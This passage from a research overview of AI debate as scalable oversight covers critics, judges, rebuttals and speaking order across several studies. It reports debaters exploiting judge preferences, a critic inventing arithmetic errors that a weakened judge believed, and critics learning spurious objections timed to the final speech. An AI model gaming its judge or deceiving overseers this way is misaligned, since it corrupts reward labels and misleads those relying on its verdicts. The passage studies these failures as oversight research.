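Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding whichever of two solutions the judge preferred, with no critic. The policy exploited the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time. The judge's preferences depended on more than correctness, and Tripathi and colleagues found something similar when they rewrote losing answers in a more assertive style.

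### Two framings of the critic's role

The researchers gave Bob one of two prompts. In the "Honest Broker" prompt, they told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that changed the answer. In the other, they told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice and never to suggest that her solution was correct.

Both versions ended up behaving the same way. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely later, and he learned to object to ambiguities in the problem's wording as well as to real gaps in the argument. This happened because conceding to a correct solution earns Bob almost no reward under either prompt.

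A biased instruction would probably have a longer-lasting effect in the judge's prompt than in a debater's. Training can override a debater's prompt because the reward depends only on the verdict. But a frozen judge uses the same prompt for every verdict, so any framing bias in that prompt stays in the reward.

Even the effect of a debater's prompt can last through training. In another test, the researchers told Bob to push a weakened judge towards the wrong verdict. He kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge kept believing him. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob, so solutions can get better even while critiques mislead the judge.

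### Giving the generator the last word

Adding a rebuttal changes who speaks last. Early runs with the standard judge showed no benefit from the rebuttal. The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Under this judge, Alice's accuracy held up best with the rebuttal, less well with only a critique, and worst without Bob. The weakened judge with a rebuttal nearly matched the standard judge without one.

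This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speaking order, because the rebuttal also gave the judge more text and gave Alice a chance to correct false claims. The judge's prompt also included an instruction to ignore "who spoke last" in debates with a rebuttal, but not in debates without one.

The paper measures judge quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which can't separate these explanations. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the judge's verdicts match the true ones. Suppose half the solutions are correct, and the judge's log-odds of accepting are 1.5 for a correct solution and −1.5 for a wrong one. The coefficient is then 0.64. If an advantage for the critic lowers both log-odds by 2, the coefficient falls to 0.43, although the judge distinguishes the solutions as well as before. A rebuttal could therefore raise the coefficient just by offsetting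 the critic's advantage.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found that rebuttals had mixed effects. Instead of training a debater, which takes more compute, its researchers sampled many solutions, critiques and rebuttals from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and selected the ones that did best with a weaker judge. Adding a rebuttal made the selected solutions more accurate on programming and visual puzzles. On formal proofs, the generator won more often with a rebuttal but was right less often. An advantage for the last speaker could produce that result, but so could a persuasive rebuttal in any position.

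Selecting stronger critiques made almost no difference in these tests. In the DeepMind experiment, early runs with a fixed critic did no better than training without one. Arcadia's test covered only 28 questions and updated no model, so it couldn't show what a critic might learn over a long training run.

### When a critic improves the reward labels

Debate can help in training only if the critic makes the judge's verdicts more accurate. In May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, without training any debaters. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one model proposes a solution and then argues for it unopposed. Their score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

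| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

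Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. With a simpler judge prompt, the first gain fell to 7.3 points. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so these five pairings can't show whether either condition is enough alone. In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes the condition as a minimum level of judge ability.

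If a judge just repeats the critic's view, training would reward the critic whether or not its objection was sound. The critics in this study could agree with a solution and were not trained to win. Bob often conceded at first and then learned not to, so a critic that improves labels before training may become less useful as training proceeds.

Removing the rebuttals barely changed the verdicts in the three successful pairings. This doesn't show that the last word is unimportant, because both sides wrote their speeches in each round simultaneously.

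### Training without a fixed last speaker

An earlier experiment had no fixed last speaker. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on simultaneous two-round debates about short stories and showed the judge the debaters in random order. Each training pair contained two speeches for the same answer at the same point in a debate, so an advantage for one answer helped both speeches and mostly cancelled out. After training, the judge picked the right answer 4 percentage points more often.

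The reward was the judge's stated probability, so a large offset could still have shrunk the differences between speeches. Using log-odds would have cancelled a constant offset exactly, but that doesn't guarantee a better debater. When Arnesen and colleagues tried log-odds for other reasons, the resulting debaters won only 42% of debates against those trained on plain probabilities, perhaps because log-odds give so much weight to small changes near certainty.

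### Has anyone tested speaking order alone?

No published study seems to have changed only the speaking order during training and then measured what the debaters learned. The DeepMind critic always spoke after Alice's solution and before either her rebuttal or the verdict, and Arnesen and colleagues randomized the order throughout. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models on a protocol in which one model breaks a claim into parts and another estimates how likely each part is to be true. The models settled into useless strategies, but the experiment didn't vary the speaking order.

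The most suggestive behaviour comes from a project that trained Qwen3-30B debaters on easier maths problems and that Kenton and colleagues contrast with their own. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In the longer debates, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final speech, when the generator could no longer reply. This strategy depends on speaking last, but we can't tell how much of the behaviour came from speaking order, because the critic spoke last in both of the project's debate formats and its reward always favoured rejecting the solution.
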